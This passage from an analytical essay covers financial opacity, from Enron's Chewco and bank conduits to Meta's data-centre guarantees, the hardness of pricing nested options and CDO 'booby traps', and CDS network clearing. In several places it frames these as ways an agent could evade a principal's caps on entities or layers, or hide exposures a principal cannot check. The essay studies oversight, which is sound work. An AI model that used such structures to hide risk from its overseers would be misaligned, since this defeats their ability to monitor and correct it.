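For 1997, an arrangement involving $6.6 million changed how Enron should have reported more than a hundred times as much debt. This is possible when a test has a sharp threshold, because a small side agreement can move a large structure across it. Enron announced the restatement in November 2001 and filed for bankruptcy less than a month later, although Chewco was only one of its problems. Kopper and a friend to whom he had transferred part of his interest received more than $10 million for the $125,000 investment.

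Enron may also have used side promises to keep the risk of some assets it sold. Late in 1999, it sold interests in seven assets to two partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. It bought back five of them after the reporting period ended. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that in three of these deals Enron had agreed in advance to protect the partnerships against loss. A seller that makes such a promise keeps the risk, so the deal is closer to a loan than a sale. The investigators also thought some of the repurchases might have innocent explanations.

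Even a careful reading of the main contracts would not have revealed any of this. American law lets the receiver of a failed bank disregard many undisclosed side agreements, but Enron's shareholders had no such protection.

### Off-balance-sheet exposures: commercial paper conduits

Banks used guarantees on a much larger scale before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. They set up vehicles called conduits to buy assets such as mortgages and loans, which typically had three to five years to run. The conduits paid for these assets by selling short-term debt called commercial paper, mostly to money market funds. The paper usually fell due within 30 days, so the conduits had to keep selling new paper to pay off the old.

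Outstanding commercial paper issued by conduits grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007 (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013, *Securitization without risk transfer*). Money market funds thought it safe largely because the sponsoring bank guaranteed it. If a conduit could not sell new paper, the bank had to make sure investors were repaid in full. The bank therefore kept nearly all the risk of assets that were no longer on its balance sheet.

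#### Why the banks did it

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The capital required for a guarantee depended on its type. A credit guarantee covered the conduit's paper whatever happened to the assets, and required as much capital as if the bank had kept the assets. A liquidity guarantee applied only while the assets were not in default. Regulators assumed it did not cover bad loans, and before 2004 American banks did not have to hold capital against it.

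The banks then defined default so that the conduit's paper nearly always fell due before the assets counted as in default. In most cases, default required a slow-moving measure, such as the rate of late payments, to pass a set level. A liquidity guarantee therefore protected investors almost as well as a credit guarantee.

From 2004, American regulators required a bank that gave a liquidity guarantee to a conduit to hold a tenth of the capital it would have needed if it held the loans itself. At the standard rate of 8%, a bank with $1 billion of ordinary loans needed $80 million of capital. If it moved the loans to a conduit and guaranteed the conduit's liquidity, it needed $8 million. Fees for the guarantees could be very small. Deutsche Bank reported fees of €6 million on commitments of €6.3 billion, about 0.1%.

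A more innocent explanation is that a bank often knows more about the loans than outside investors do, and a guarantee gives it a reason to choose them carefully. Acharya and colleagues accept this in part, but argue that it does not explain why the banks kept all the risk of mostly high-quality assets.

They also found that, among 126 large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to their assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees. Exposure averaged 25% of a bank's equity, and it was about 10 percentage points lower when the ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation higher. They found no such pattern for credit guarantees, which gave investors nearly the same protection but did not reduce the capital a bank had to hold. Spain and Portugal required full capital for conduit assets, and their banks did not sponsor conduits. This comparison is persuasive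 because it separates the wish to own the assets from the wish to avoid the capital rule.

The capital ratio that regulators monitored had no statistically significant relationship with conduit exposure, probably because banks used conduits to keep that ratio up. Acharya and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law.

#### A rule change and a cheap way round it

Enron's collapse led American accounting standard-setters to review vehicles of this kind, and in 2003 they told banks to consolidate their conduits. But a bank could still leave a conduit off its accounts if it sold the conduit's expected loss, which is the probability of default multiplied by the loss if default occurs, to someone else. This expected loss was tiny because defaults on such assets had been very rare.

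Banks therefore sold small "expected loss notes" to outside investors. By one estimate, the notes came to 0.1% of conduit assets. At that rate, a conduit with $10 billion of assets would sell a $10 million note. If the assets lost 5%, or $500 million, the investor would bear $10 million and the bank about $490 million. To meet the new rule, Citibank restructured two large conduits with $93 billion of paper and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

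#### Who bore the losses

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, saying it could no longer value them. Investors lost confidence in conduits as well. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits had to pay on overnight paper, over the main American short-term rate, rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Conduits' outstanding paper fell to $833 billion by December.

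Few of the investors lost money. Only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and none of that had a credit or liquidity guarantee. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, and outside investors no more than about $5 billion. These estimates are uncertain because they assume that the assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value, as nobody published loss rates for the conduits. The division of the losses is more certain than their size because it follows from who was repaid.

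The exposures were large relative to the banks' capital. At the start of 2007, Citigroup had $92.7 billion of conduit paper and $90.9 billion of core regulatory capital. The Dutch bank ABN Amro had more than twice its capital in conduit paper.

Unlike Archegos's portfolio, these arrangements were publicly disclosed. Moody's, a credit rating agency, published reports that named the sponsor of each conduit it rated and described the guarantees. Citibank explained its restructuring in its annual filing. But the guarantees were so complicated that shareholders may not have fully understood them. Banks with more conduit exposure lost more of their share value in August 2007, but there was no such difference in any of the previous seven months.

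### How the consolidation rules responded

Standard-setters replaced the arithmetic test with a broader test of control. Under the American version, which took effect in 2010, a company must consolidate a variable interest entity if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's economic performance and bears losses or receives benefits that could be significant to the entity. The international standard, IFRS 10, took effect in 2013 and applies a similar test to entities of every kind. An investor controls an entity if it has power over the entity, its returns vary with the entity's performance, and it can use its power to affect those returns.

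A bank that chooses a conduit's assets and guarantees its debts would normally meet both tests. Selling a small note to an outsider would not change the result, because the bank could still bear significant losses. American bank regulators also withdrew the special capital treatment for conduits in 2010.

The new rules would probably also bring the building companies in the 13-company example back onto the property company's accounts, because it manages them and takes their gains and losses through swaps.

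Control tests miss a firm's exposure to companies it does not control. Archegos stood to gain or lose billions on ViacomCBS but did not run it, so no consolidation rule would have brought ViacomCBS onto its accounts. A balance sheet would not have shown the size of the bet either, because accountants record a swap at its current value, which is usually close to zero at signing, whether the swap covers $1 million of shares or $1 billion.

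The tests also depend on judgements about which activities matter most and who directs them, and companies can divide up decision-making with those judgements in mind.

### Data centres in 2025 and 2026

Technology companies now use outside vehicles and guarantees to finance data centres for AI. In July 2026 Meta (2026) announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to build and own a campus in El Paso, Texas, for about $14 billion. BlackRock's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The venture's financing includes $12.5 billion of debt.

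Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings worth about $2.3 billion, and BlackRock contributed about $4.9 billion in cash. Meta then took out about $1 billion so that BlackRock would hold roughly 80% and Meta 20%. Outside money therefore plays a much larger part than it did in Chewco, although BlackRock is paying for some of its investment with the borrowed money.

Meta will manage the construction and the property and will be the only initial occupant. Its leases run for four years, and it can extend them four times, for up to 20 years in total. Tenants of this size typically sign leases of at least 10 years, according to the property news site Bisnow. A lender to the venture would worry that Meta might leave after four years and that no other tenant would pay a similar rent for the campus.

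Meta addresses that worry with residual value guarantees. If certain conditions are met in the first 16 years of the leases, Meta pays at most the shortfall between the campus's fair value and a guaranteed amount, which starts at about $13 billion and declines over time.

Suppose Meta leaves after the first four years, when the guaranteed amount has fallen to an illustrative $11 billion. If the campus is then worth $12 billion, Meta owes nothing under the guarantee. If demand for AI computing has slumped and the campus is worth $7 billion, Meta may owe up to $4 billion. In effect, Meta has sold the venture a put option. It is also likely to have to pay when its own business is doing badly, since the slump that made it want to leave would probably have reduced the campus's value too.

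Meta used the same approach in October 2025 for Hyperion, a campus in Louisiana that will cost about $27 billion. As Meta (2025) describes the terms, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture. Meta leases the campus for an initial four years and has given a capped guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. The project's bonds last about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), so investors are lending for about six times as long as Meta has agreed to stay. The guarantee did much to make that gap acceptable to investors, and it set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

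The contracts may leave Meta with further risks. Findvalue23, an individual investor, reports in *Study* that Meta must cover construction costs above 105% of the budget and pay full rent even if the building is late, in return for credits that it recovers gradually.

Other companies have made similar promises. American technology companies issued up to $300 billion of guarantees for data centres and chips in the year to September 2026, according to press reports relayed in 金融界's *AI债务风险比想象更高！科技巨头3000亿美元“表外担保”暗藏在脚注里* (2026). The chipmaker Broadcom, for example, provided about $29 billion of support for a vehicle that buys chips and leases them to the AI company Anthropic. The $300 billion total is a second-hand figure and a maximum, so it is only a rough guide to what the companies might have to pay.

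#### What Meta discloses, and where

Obligations kept off the balance sheet can still be public. Meta announced the ownership split, the lease terms, the existence of the guarantees and the approximate size of the El Paso guarantee in press releases on its investor website. As of 31 March 2026, before the El Paso deal, Meta had about $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun and $237.67 billion of contractual commitments that it could not cancel, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its quarterly filing. Meta expects to get computing capacity and other goods for the money, so neither figure is a forecast of losses.

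Some of these obligations will reach the balance sheet later. Under American accounting rules, a tenant records a lease as a liability when the lease begins. The liability includes rent for the initial term and any extension the tenant is reasonably certain to take, but only the part of a residual value guarantee that it will probably have to pay. A four-year lease with a guarantee can therefore produce a much smaller liability than a 20-year lease on the same building, even if Meta stays for 20 years.

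It is less clear whether Meta should consolidate the ventures. Meta manages both projects, is the tenant and bears part of the risk that the buildings lose value, but outside investors own most of each venture. EY, Meta's auditor, listed the Hyperion arrangement as a key audit matter, according to gmt8press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026). This means that auditing the arrangement required especially difficult judgement, not that EY thought the accounting was wrong.

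The Straits Times article compares these deals to the risks that banks moved off their balance sheets before 2008. The comparison is fair in one respect: in both cases, a guarantee returns part of the loss to the company that gave it. But the banks' conduits had to refinance their paper every few weeks, so they could fail within days. Bonds that last 24 years do not create that danger, and Meta would have years to see a problem coming. To find Meta's total exposure, an investor would still have to combine the press releases with the notes and estimate the campuses' value in a slump.

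### Would a cap on entities have caught these exposures?

A cap on entity count or nesting depth would not have constrained Archegos, because a swap does not require a subsidiary and Hwang could have held the whole $160 billion of exposure through one company. He did need banks willing to trade, so a limit on counterparties might have slowed him down. That limit would also have pushed him towards larger positions with fewer banks, each of which would have seen more of the total.

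Chewco is a less straightforward case because the deal used several new entities, including Big River and Little River. But other people formally owned these entities, and Enron's half share of JEDI was not a majority, so an ordinary count of Enron's companies would have left them all out. A principal who counted every entity whose debts Enron had guaranteed would have found Chewco immediately, but only by looking at contracts.

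Even a count that included conduits would have given little warning. Citigroup's two restructured conduits had $93 billion of paper but would have added only two entries to its long list of subsidiaries. Across the industry, 127 sponsors had 301 conduits at the start of 2007.

Meta's minority stakes would also escape a cap on majority-owned companies. According to findvalue23, Meta and Blue Owl own Hyperion through a company, Beignet, which owns another, Laidley. If a principal counted both companies, Meta's total would rise by two and its nesting depth might reach the limit. Meta could then ask Blue Owl's funds to own the whole venture, with the lease and guarantee unchanged. Its count would fall again, but it would still owe the same payment if it left and the campus had lost its value.

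## How hard can a single contract be to understand?

Meta's data-centre guarantees are easy to explain, even if their eventual cost is uncertain. Other contracts can be too hard to understand even for a reader who has the complete text and knows every relevant probability. One reason is that a contract can have its own layers, so an agent can use them to recreate the nesting that a principal has banned from the ownership tree.

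Suppose the top company owns a property company, whose only asset is a building company. The building company owes $600,000, due in December, and the property company owes $300,000, due in June. Because of limited liability, an owner can abandon a company rather than pay what it owes. In December, the building company's shares will therefore be worth the value of the building minus $600,000, or nothing if the building is worth less than that, which is what a call option on the building with an exercise price of $600,000 would pay. In June, the top company must decide whether to pay $300,000 to keep those shares, so in effect it holds an option to buy an option.

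The top company could get the same position from one contract with a bank and own no subsidiaries. The nesting depth would fall from 2 to 0, but anyone valuing the contract would still have to work through both decisions. This is difficult because the debts fall due on different dates, so the decision in June depends on what people then expect the building to be worth in December. If both debts fell due on the same day, the two layers would reduce to a single option with an exercise price of $900,000.

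### Contracts as small programs

*Composing contracts* (Peyton Jones, Eber and Seward, 2000) shows how to build many financial contracts from ten basic parts. One part pays a single unit of a currency immediately. Another multiplies a contract's payments by any number that both sides can observe, such as the noon temperature in Los Angeles. Others join two contracts, let the holder choose between two contracts, or swap the two sides' rights and duties in a contract.

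"Composing Contracts" opens with a simplified version of a contract that traders really use, in which one choice contains another. On 30 June 2000, the holder chooses between two offers. The first is a loan of £100 in January 2001, with £105 to repay in February 2002. The second lends the same £100 but lets the holder wait until 15 December 2000 to choose between repaying £106 in February 2002 and £112 in February 2003.

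An option needs only four of the ten parts. One lets the holder choose between the underlying contract and a second part, an empty contract with no rights or duties. A third sets the last date for the choice, and a fourth makes the holder wait until that date. The underlying contract can be anything, including another option built the same way. Each layer adds the same few parts, so a contract with 50 layers is only about 50 times as long as one with a single layer, and might fill a few pages.

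Writing contracts this way has advantages. A financial engineer who saw a draft of the paper called the lack of a precise way to describe complex contracts "the bane of our lives". Software can read the description and produce a payment schedule or a decision tree, and the value of the whole contract follows from the values of its parts. But to value an option, someone has to know what the underlying contract would be worth in every situation that might exist on the exercise date, and the number of situations can grow much faster than the text.

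### Easy to write, hard to solve

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because doubling ten times multiplies the work by 1,024. Such a problem may be easy with a few items, but it soon becomes impossible in practice as more are added.

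Some problems are also much harder in one direction than the other. Multiplying 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977 takes a few minutes with pen and paper. Finding the two factors given only 39,888,977 takes far longer, and the gap widens as the numbers grow. No known method can practically factor a well-chosen 1,000-digit number on an ordinary computer.

Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, use factoring to construct a contract that only its author can price. The contract includes a 1,000-digit number and pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to the nearest whole number, matches the last digit of one of that number's factors. In a toy version with 39,888,977, it would pay if unemployment rounded to 3% or 9%. A seller who made the number by multiplying two primes knows the winning digits and needs only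 a reasonable unemployment forecast to price the contract. A buyer who can't factor the number can't price it, even though the contract fits in a paragraph.

Nothing like this "factoring derivative" trades in real markets, and a principal presumably would not let an agent sign one. An honest agent could also remove the difficulty by revealing the two factors, which the principal could check with one multiplication. Contracts that look ordinary, or that even the agent cannot price, are a more serious problem.

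### Options on options

Braverman and Pasricha (2014), in *The computational hardness of pricing compound options*, study contracts that can be hard for both sides to price. A compound option is an option on another option. In one of their examples, the inner option gives the right to buy a Google share for $900 on 1 July 2015. The outer option gives the right to buy two of those inner options for $50 each on 1 July 2014.

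An analyst could price the inner option by simulating, say, 1,000 possible share prices for July 2015 and averaging the payoffs. The outer option's value depends on what the inner one will be worth in July 2014, so the analyst would have to simulate 1,000 situations on that date and then run 1,000 simulations of the following year for each one. That takes a million simulations, and a third layer would raise the number to a billion.

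#### Two coin flips

Braverman and Pasricha prove that no shortcut around this simulation is likely to work for every contract. A case with two coin flips shows how the proof works.

Suppose an asset will pay $1 or nothing, depending on two flips of a fair coin. An inner contract lets its holder sell two of these assets for 50 cents each, after the first flip but before the second. An outer contract lets its holder sell two of the inner contracts for 50 cents each, before either flip. A right to sell something for 50 cents has value only if the thing is worth less than 50 cents at the time.

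In the first case, the asset pays if the two flips match. After the first flip, whatever it shows, the asset has an even chance of paying and is worth exactly 50 cents, so the inner contract is worthless. The outer contract lets its holder sell two worthless contracts for 50 cents each, so it is worth $1.

Now let the asset pay only if both flips are heads. If the first flip is heads, the asset is again worth 50 cents and the inner contract is worthless. If the first flip is tails, the asset can't pay, so the inner contract is worth $1. Before the first flip, the inner contract is therefore worth 50 cents on average, and the outer contract is worth nothing.

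The outer contract's price answers a question in logic. It is $1 if, for every result of the first flip, there is some result of the second that makes the asset pay, and otherwise it is zero. In symbols, with *a* and *b* for the two flips and φ for the rule that decides whether the asset pays, the contract is worth $1 exactly when

∀*a* ∃*b* φ(*a*, *b*)

is true. The symbols ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is") are quantifiers, and each layer of options adds one. With 100 flips and 100 layers, the price depends on a statement of the form "for every first flip there is a second flip such that for every third flip...". Asking whether a chess player can force a win has the same structure, because the player needs a reply to every move, then a reply to every move after that.

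Questions like this are among the hardest in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Pricing compound options with no limit on layers is "PSPACE-hard", meaning a fast way to price all of them would give a fast way to solve every problem in the class. Computer scientists generally believe no such method exists. The obvious approach, following every possible sequence of flips, takes little memory, but 100 flips have about 10^30 sequences.

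The result holds even when nothing is hidden and everyone is honest. The buyer knows that the coin is fair and can quickly work out what the asset pays after any given sequence. An honest agent would face the same calculation as its principal. Even if the agent had enough computing power to find the price, the principal might have no quick way to check it, whereas the factors of a number can be checked by multiplying them.

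#### Three or four layers

A contract with 100 layers would be unusual, so Braverman and Pasricha also study contracts with only a few. For these, they assume the buyer can run a model of the market as often as it likes but cannot look inside the model for shortcuts. This is roughly how analysts use simulations.

Each layer in this part of the proof is a tranche, a claim on one slice of the value of the layer below. The tranche is worth nothing if the layer below is priced at *p* or less, and its full $1 if that price is at least *p* + δ. When δ is 0.001, a difference of a tenth of a cent in one layer's price can move the next layer's price from zero to $1.

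Sampling is a slow way to get precise answers. A pollster who wants a result ten times as precise has to survey roughly a hundred times as many people. In general, estimating a probability to within δ takes about 1/δ² samples. For two layers, the analyst needs a precision of δ², which takes about 1/δ⁴ samples, and *k* layers take about 1/δ^(2*k*). The table uses δ = 0.001, ignores constant factors and assumes a computer that runs the model a billion times a second.

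| Layers | Runs of the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^6 | a thousandth of a second |
| 2 | 10^12 | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 10^18 | 32 years |
| 4 | 10^24 | 32 million years |

Even if two firms know the same facts, the one with more computers may have an advantage in pricing such contracts. This could matter for a principal whose agent runs on far more hardware than the principal can use to check it.

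### Hidden lemons

Arora and colleagues study a different danger, in which the seller knows something the buyer doesn't. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970. In the example from a shorter article of the same title (2011), a working used car is worth $1,000, but one car in five is a worthless "lemon". A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800. Owners of working cars may refuse to sell at that price, leaving only lemons on the market.

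Financial products can reduce this problem. Suppose a bank owns 100 mortgages, each of which has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays $1 million. The bank sells a claim on the first $80 million and keeps the rest. If defaults are independent, the chance that more than 20 mortgages default is less than one in a thousand, so the buyer doesn't need to know much about any particular mortgage. This product is called a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, and the claim on the first $80 million is its senior tranche.

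But a bank that sells many CDOs at once can choose which loans go into which. Suppose each CDO contains 10,000 risky loans, half of which normally default, and pays a fixed amount unless more than 5,150 default. The number of defaults typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, so the chance that the CDO fails to pay is about 0.1%. If the bank knows that certain loans will default and puts 600 of these lemons into one CDO, the expected number of defaults rises to 5,300 (600 + 9,400 ÷ 2), and the CDO almost certainly fails, although 94% of its loans are normal.

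The bank can therefore ruin a few CDOs by concentrating lemons in them, without filling them entirely, while the others look slightly better than they should. Arora and colleagues call this pattern a "booby trap".

#### Why public pools don't solve it

Suppose the bank publishes the contents of every pool. Loans come in classes, such as loans to similar borrowers in one region, and some classes consist entirely of lemons. A buyer can draw a diagram with the classes on one side and the CDOs on the other, with a line joining each CDO to every class it contains loans from. The trap is a dense subgraph, which is a group of classes and a group of CDOs with unusually many lines between them.

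The buyer doesn't know which classes are lemons, so it has to search for any such group. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible group, and would almost never find such a group if the bank had filled the pools at random. But if 20 of 1,000 classes are lemons, there are about 3 × 10^41 possible groups of 20.

Quicker methods exist, such as looking for pairs of CDOs with unusually many classes in common. Arora and colleagues surveyed these methods and found a wide range of traps that would escape all of them and still be costly for buyers. They then assumed that no fast method can distinguish pools with such a trap from random ones. This is a conjecture, but other researchers found it plausible enough to propose a cryptographic system based partly on it. A better search method would reduce the damage a seller could do.

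On that assumption, the damage depends on the type of product. The table compares how much buyers lose because of the lemons with how much someone who bought all the loans would lose.

| Product | Random pools | Pools with a trap |
|---|---|---|
| CDO that pays a fixed amount or nothing | much less | much more |
| Ordinary senior tranche | much less | less, but more than with random pools |
| Fixed-or-nothing CDO made from other fixed-or-nothing CDOs | almost nothing | nearly everything the product could pay |

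Ordinary tranches are safer because extra defaults reduce the payment gradually. The last row shows that an extra layer can make tampering worse, because a trap that ruins some of the inner CDOs can push the outer one past its own threshold. These results describe very large numbers of loans and products. Arora and colleagues say most of the effects are already significant once the numbers reach the thousands, but they do not estimate losses on actual CDOs.

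An honest seller has no simple way to prove that there is no trap. Waiting for the outcome may not help either. Buyers can identify lemon classes afterwards if every loan in them defaults. But if default rates range from 20% to 80% in good classes and from 50% to 80% in lemon classes, half the good classes are indistinguishable from lemons. Arora and colleagues argue that buyers might then never find the trap.

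An agent poses this danger only if it knows which assets are bad and keeps that information from its principal. With a list of the lemons, the principal could count in seconds how many each pool held. Honesty is therefore a good remedy for hidden lemons, but it would not make a compound option easier to price.

### Can a seller use pools that buyers can check?

Zuckerman (2019), in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, proposes requiring sellers to divide assets among products according to a diagram chosen in advance. The seller may still decide which asset goes in which position. A buyer can easily check that the seller followed the diagram, and mathematicians can prove beforehand that the diagram contains no dense subgraph.

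The diagrams Zuckerman uses are expander graphs, in which any small group of assets reaches nearly as many different products as possible. For example, suppose each asset goes into 20 products and 100 assets are lemons, which makes 2,000 placements. Without restrictions, a seller could put all of them into 100 products, with 20 lemons in each. But if the diagram guarantees that any 100 assets reach at least 1,900 different products, at least 1,800 of those products must contain exactly one lemon. The seller can then use at most 200 of the 2,000 placements to put lemons together in the same products.

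Zuckerman proved that, under that guarantee, rearranging the lemons can change a tranche's total value across all the products by at most a tenth of the limit that applies without the guarantee. The theorem covers assets whose risks are linked through the wider economy, which is more realistic than the assumption in Arora and colleagues' model that loans are independent. A regulator could require the diagrams, or sellers could adopt them to attract buyers.

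The idea is convincing, but the construction is not yet practical. With a million assets and a million products, Zuckerman's formulas give a useful guarantee against only one lemon. Most randomly drawn diagrams would do much better, but it seems hard to certify that any particular one does. Zuckerman also leaves open how to protect CDOs made from other CDOs, where Arora and colleagues found the largest losses.

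As another defence, Arora and colleagues suggest changing how the payment depends on the assets. When the payment depends on a simple count of defaults, a few lemons can push the count over the threshold. With a different formula, the seller would need many more lemons in each product, which would make the trap dense enough for existing methods to find. They leave the details to a later paper.

### How hard are ordinary contracts?

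Hardness proofs of this kind concern worst cases. A problem can be PSPACE-hard even if nearly every example that comes up in practice is easy.

In *The Compound BSDE Method*, Huang and Oosterlee (2026) trained neural networks to price options nested up to five deep. They assumed a standard model in which a share's price moves randomly but continuously. On a laptop with 16 GB of memory, their method priced a five-layer option at 0.639, compared with 0.640 from an exact formula. Its prices for two, three and four layers were also within 0.6% of the exact values. Its estimates of how the option's price responds to the share price were less accurate, with an error of about 2% at five layers.

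This doesn't contradict Braverman and Pasricha, because in the standard model each option's value on any date depends only on the current share price, and a small change in that price changes the value only slightly. An analyst can therefore work backwards from the last date with one curve per layer, so each layer adds to the work instead of multiplying it. In the coin-flip contracts, the value can depend on the entire history of flips, and changing a single flip can move it from zero to $1.

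If an agent only wanted to earn a return, its principal's contracts would probably be like the easy cases, because counterparties also have to price what they sign. The contracts might be harder to understand if the principal also capped their number, because the agent would then have a reason to put more into each one.

Experts in real markets disagree about the value of complex contracts, but the evidence doesn't show that limited computing power is the reason. The 2011 article reports that Bernardo and Cornell (1997) found that sophisticated investment banks' valuations of the same product could easily differ by 17%. Another study suggested that a single bank's valuations of different tranches of one derivative might be inconsistent. The banks may have used different models and assumptions.

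Sellers can also exploit buyers in simpler ways than planting a dense subgraph. In 2010 the SEC alleged that Goldman Sachs had worked with Paulson, an investor betting against mortgages, to pick especially bad ones for a product called Abacus. ABN Amro and a German bank, IKB, bought parts of it without knowing how Goldman had selected the mortgages, and lost almost $1 billion within months. The alleged scheme relied on withholding information, not on a hard mathematical problem. A principal should probably worry about what its agent leaves out before worrying about contracts that nobody can price.

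### Would limits on layers or leverage help?

The number of layers in a contract is generally a poor measure of how hard it is to understand. A cap of two layers would make a large difference in Braverman and Pasricha's simulation model, where two layers take minutes and four take millions of years. But two options that fall due on the same day collapse into one, and a booby trap needs only a single layer of CDOs. The 2011 article adds an example from Brunnermeier and Oehmke, in which the shares of an investment bank that owns CDOs made from other CDOs would count as extremely complex, although people trade them easily every day.

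Leverage may be a better target. Suppose an asset depends on 30 coin flips and pays $1 after every sequence except one, so it fails about once in a billion times. Now build a chain of 30 call options on it, each giving the right to buy two of the contract below for 50 cents apiece. The top option is worth nothing, but it would be worth $1 if the asset always paid. To price it, a buyer has to know whether a one-in-a-billion failure exists, because each layer magnifies its effect.

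Braverman and Pasricha therefore ask whether limiting the most that a contract can pay or lose would also limit how hard it is to price. If so, a principal could control difficulty and risk with the same rule. They leave the question open, but one of their results suggests that the answer is not a simple yes. When they required each layer's price to be exactly zero or $1 on its own date, tiny differences could no longer build up from layer to layer, yet the number of simulations needed fell only slightly and still grew exponentially with the number of layers.

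Even when a contract is hard to price, a principal often needs to know the most it could lose, which can be much easier to find than a fair price. The buyer of a compound option, however many layers it has, can never lose more than its price plus whatever they later choose to pay to exercise it. The buyer's maximum gain is harder to rely on because it depends on whether the seller can pay, and the seller may have signed other contracts that the buyer has never seen.

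## Can a chain of simple contracts be understood by reading each one?

Whether a counterparty can pay depends on its other contracts and on whether the firms that owe it money can pay. A reader can therefore understand every contract in a network and still not know what any of them will pay.

The clearing problem is to find each firm's recovery rate, the share of its debts that it can pay, given what each firm owns and every contract between the firms. A firm must pay its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it is in default and divides everything it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them.

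### Networks of ordinary debts

Suppose A has $4 million and owes B $10 million, while B has $2 million and owes C $10 million. A pays B $4 million, or 40% of its debt. B then has $6 million and pays C 60% of its debt. Someone who looked only at B's books would have seen $12 million of assets against $10 million of debt and expected C to be paid in full.

This chain is easy to work out because A's income depends on nobody else, so the calculation can start there. If C also owes A $2 million, the debts form a loop with no obvious starting point. Eisenberg and Noe published a method in 2001 that handles loops by first assuming that everyone pays in full. A would then have $6 million, which is less than it owes, so A defaults. With only $6 million coming from A, B has $8 million, which is also less than it owes, so B defaults too. C can still pay its $2 million out of what it receives from B,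 so no one else defaults and the method stops. A pays 60% of its debt, B pays 80% and C pays in full.

The list of defaulters can only grow, so the method needs at most about as many rounds as there are firms. *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps* (Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston, 2017) notes that every network of ordinary debts has a solution and that researchers and stress-testers widely use this approach.

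A principal may also want to know the worst that could happen, which can be much harder to work out than the effects of a known loss. *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks* (Hemenway and Khanna, 2018) studies firms that own parts of one another and lose extra value if they fall below a critical level. A regulator knows every holding but not which of the underlying assets will fall. Finding the largest number of failures that a fall of a given size could cause is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose which ten of 100 assets fall. The result holds even without derivatives or loops, so a ban on complicated contracts would not make every question about a group easy.

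### Two firms and two swaps

A credit default swap, or CDS, is one of the simplest derivatives. It pays its holder when a named third party, the reference entity, fails to pay its debts. The payment is the swap's face value, or notional, multiplied by the share of the reference entity's debts that goes unpaid. For example, a swap with a notional of $2 million on a firm that pays 75% of its debts pays $500,000.

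Now take two firms, X and Y. Each owes $1 million to an outside lender, and each owns nothing except a $2 million swap on the other. A bank that cannot fail wrote both swaps. If r_X and r_Y are the two recovery rates, then

r_X = min(1, 2(1 − r_Y)) and r_Y = min(1, 2(1 − r_X)).

Three pairs of numbers satisfy both equations.

| X pays | Y pays | The bank pays on the swaps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $2 million |
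| 0% | 100% | $2 million |
| 67% | 67% | $1.33 million |

X and Y cannot both survive, because then neither swap would pay and neither firm would have any money. But if Y fails completely, X collects $2 million, repays its lender and keeps $1 million. It is equally consistent for X to fail completely and Y to survive.

Both lenders could read both swaps, both loans and both balance sheets and still not know which of them would lose money. In practice timing would probably decide it, since the first firm to miss a payment would rescue the other, and the contracts don't determine which firm that will be. Such a situation was plausible before 2008, when Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG were both major dealers in credit default swaps and common reference entities. Schuldenzucker and colleagues report a widespread belief that each had sold or held large amounts of swaps on the other.

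Papp and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Default Ambiguity*, show how quickly the possible outcomes multiply. If both notionals are $1 million, there are infinitely many outcomes, since X and Y can pay any shares of their debts that add up to 100%. Ten separate pairs with $2 million swaps would have 3^10, or 59,049, combined outcomes. When bankruptcy itself costs nothing, the parties together end up with the same amount of money in every outcome, so an authority choosing between outcomes always takes from someone to give to someone else. Finding the outcome with the fewest defaults is NP-hard, and so is getting reasonably close to it.

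Bankruptcy usually destroys some value, and then there may be no consistent outcome. Suppose X owes $1 million to Z, Z owes $1 million to an outside lender, X's only asset is a $2 million swap on Z, and legal costs consume everything a failed firm has. If both firms pay, the swap pays nothing, so X has no money to pay with. If X fails, Z gets nothing and fails too, so the swap pays X $2 million, which is enough to pay its debt. Without the legal costs, both firms would pay two-thirds of what they owe.

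### Building a computer out of firms

A network of four or five parties is small enough to work through by hand. To see why large networks are hard, suppose a firm W owes $1 million and holds two $1 million swaps, one on U and one on V.

| U | V | W receives | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays nothing | pays nothing | $2 million | pays in full |
| pays nothing | pays in full | $1 million | pays in full |
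| pays in full | pays nothing | $1 million | pays in full |
| pays in full | pays in full | $0 | pays nothing |

W fails only if U and V both survive. Engineers call a component that behaves like this a NAND gate, and can build any digital circuit from NAND gates alone. A firm with just one swap is even simpler. Dohn, Hansen and Klinkby (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for the Clearing Problem in Financial Networks*, compare it to an inverter, which turns a high voltage into a low one, because the firm does well when its reference entity does badly.

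Pairs of firms like X and Y can serve as the circuit's switches. Notionals of $2 million and $1 million remove the middle outcome, so one firm always survives and the other always fails. A particular firm could then fail exactly when some setting of the switches produces a certain output. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings to try.

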